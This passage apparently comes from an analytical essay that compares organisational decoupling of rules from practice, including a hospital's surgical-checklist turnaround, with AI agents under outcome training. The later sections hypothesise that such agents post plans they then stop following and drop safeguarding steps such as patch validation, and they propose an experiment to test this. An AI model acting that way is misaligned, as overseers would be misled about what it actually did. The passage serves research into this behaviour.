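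In a more encouraging case, a children's hospital raised adherence to its surgical checklist from 30% to 96% of operations in two years, according to the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2014). The hospital had expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had never defined their role. It then asked the people involved to adapt the checklist to their own work, clarified what each item meant, and standardised how teams carried it out. The underlying study appears to be *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, including Levy, 2014). The hospital made all these changes together, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

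Inspection alone changed behaviour in some of these cases, such as the disclosure of buybacks. The hospital also changed the procedure, which is probably safer when staff have good reasons for departing from it. Stricter enforcement of a rule that fits the work badly may only replace Bromley and Powell's gap between policy and practice with their gap between means and ends.

### Comparison with trained models

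Three causes of decoupling also apply to a model trained on results: reward for the result alone, weak inspection and the extra work of following the procedure. The other main causes don't apply. An organisation adopts a procedure because outsiders reward it for having one, whereas a model posts a plan because its instructions or training led it to. Chief executives who protect their cash have careers and reputations to think about, and there is no good reason to assume that a coding agent has anything similar. Tilcsik's recruits have no obvious equivalent either. Staff also learn from colleagues which rules they really have to follow. Agents that work together can copy one another's shortcuts, but ordinary outcome training changes a model's weights without any such shared norm.

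Meyer and Rowan's theory would make the wrong prediction if applied directly to AI agents. They expect formal structure and actual work to match most closely where results are easy to judge. But outcome training also depends on results that are easy to judge, and under that training an agent's plan can stop guiding its work.

The analogy therefore suggests hypotheses about models but doesn't test them. Practical drift suggests one of the better hypotheses, that training on results will first erode the steps that guard against rare problems. If validation catches a bad patch in only 1% of training tasks, it can raise the success rate by at most one percentage point, and even a small penalty for length could outweigh that gain. A developer could test this by training copies of the same agent on sets of bugs where validation matters in 1%, 5% and 20% of cases, then comparing how often each copy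 still validates its patches.
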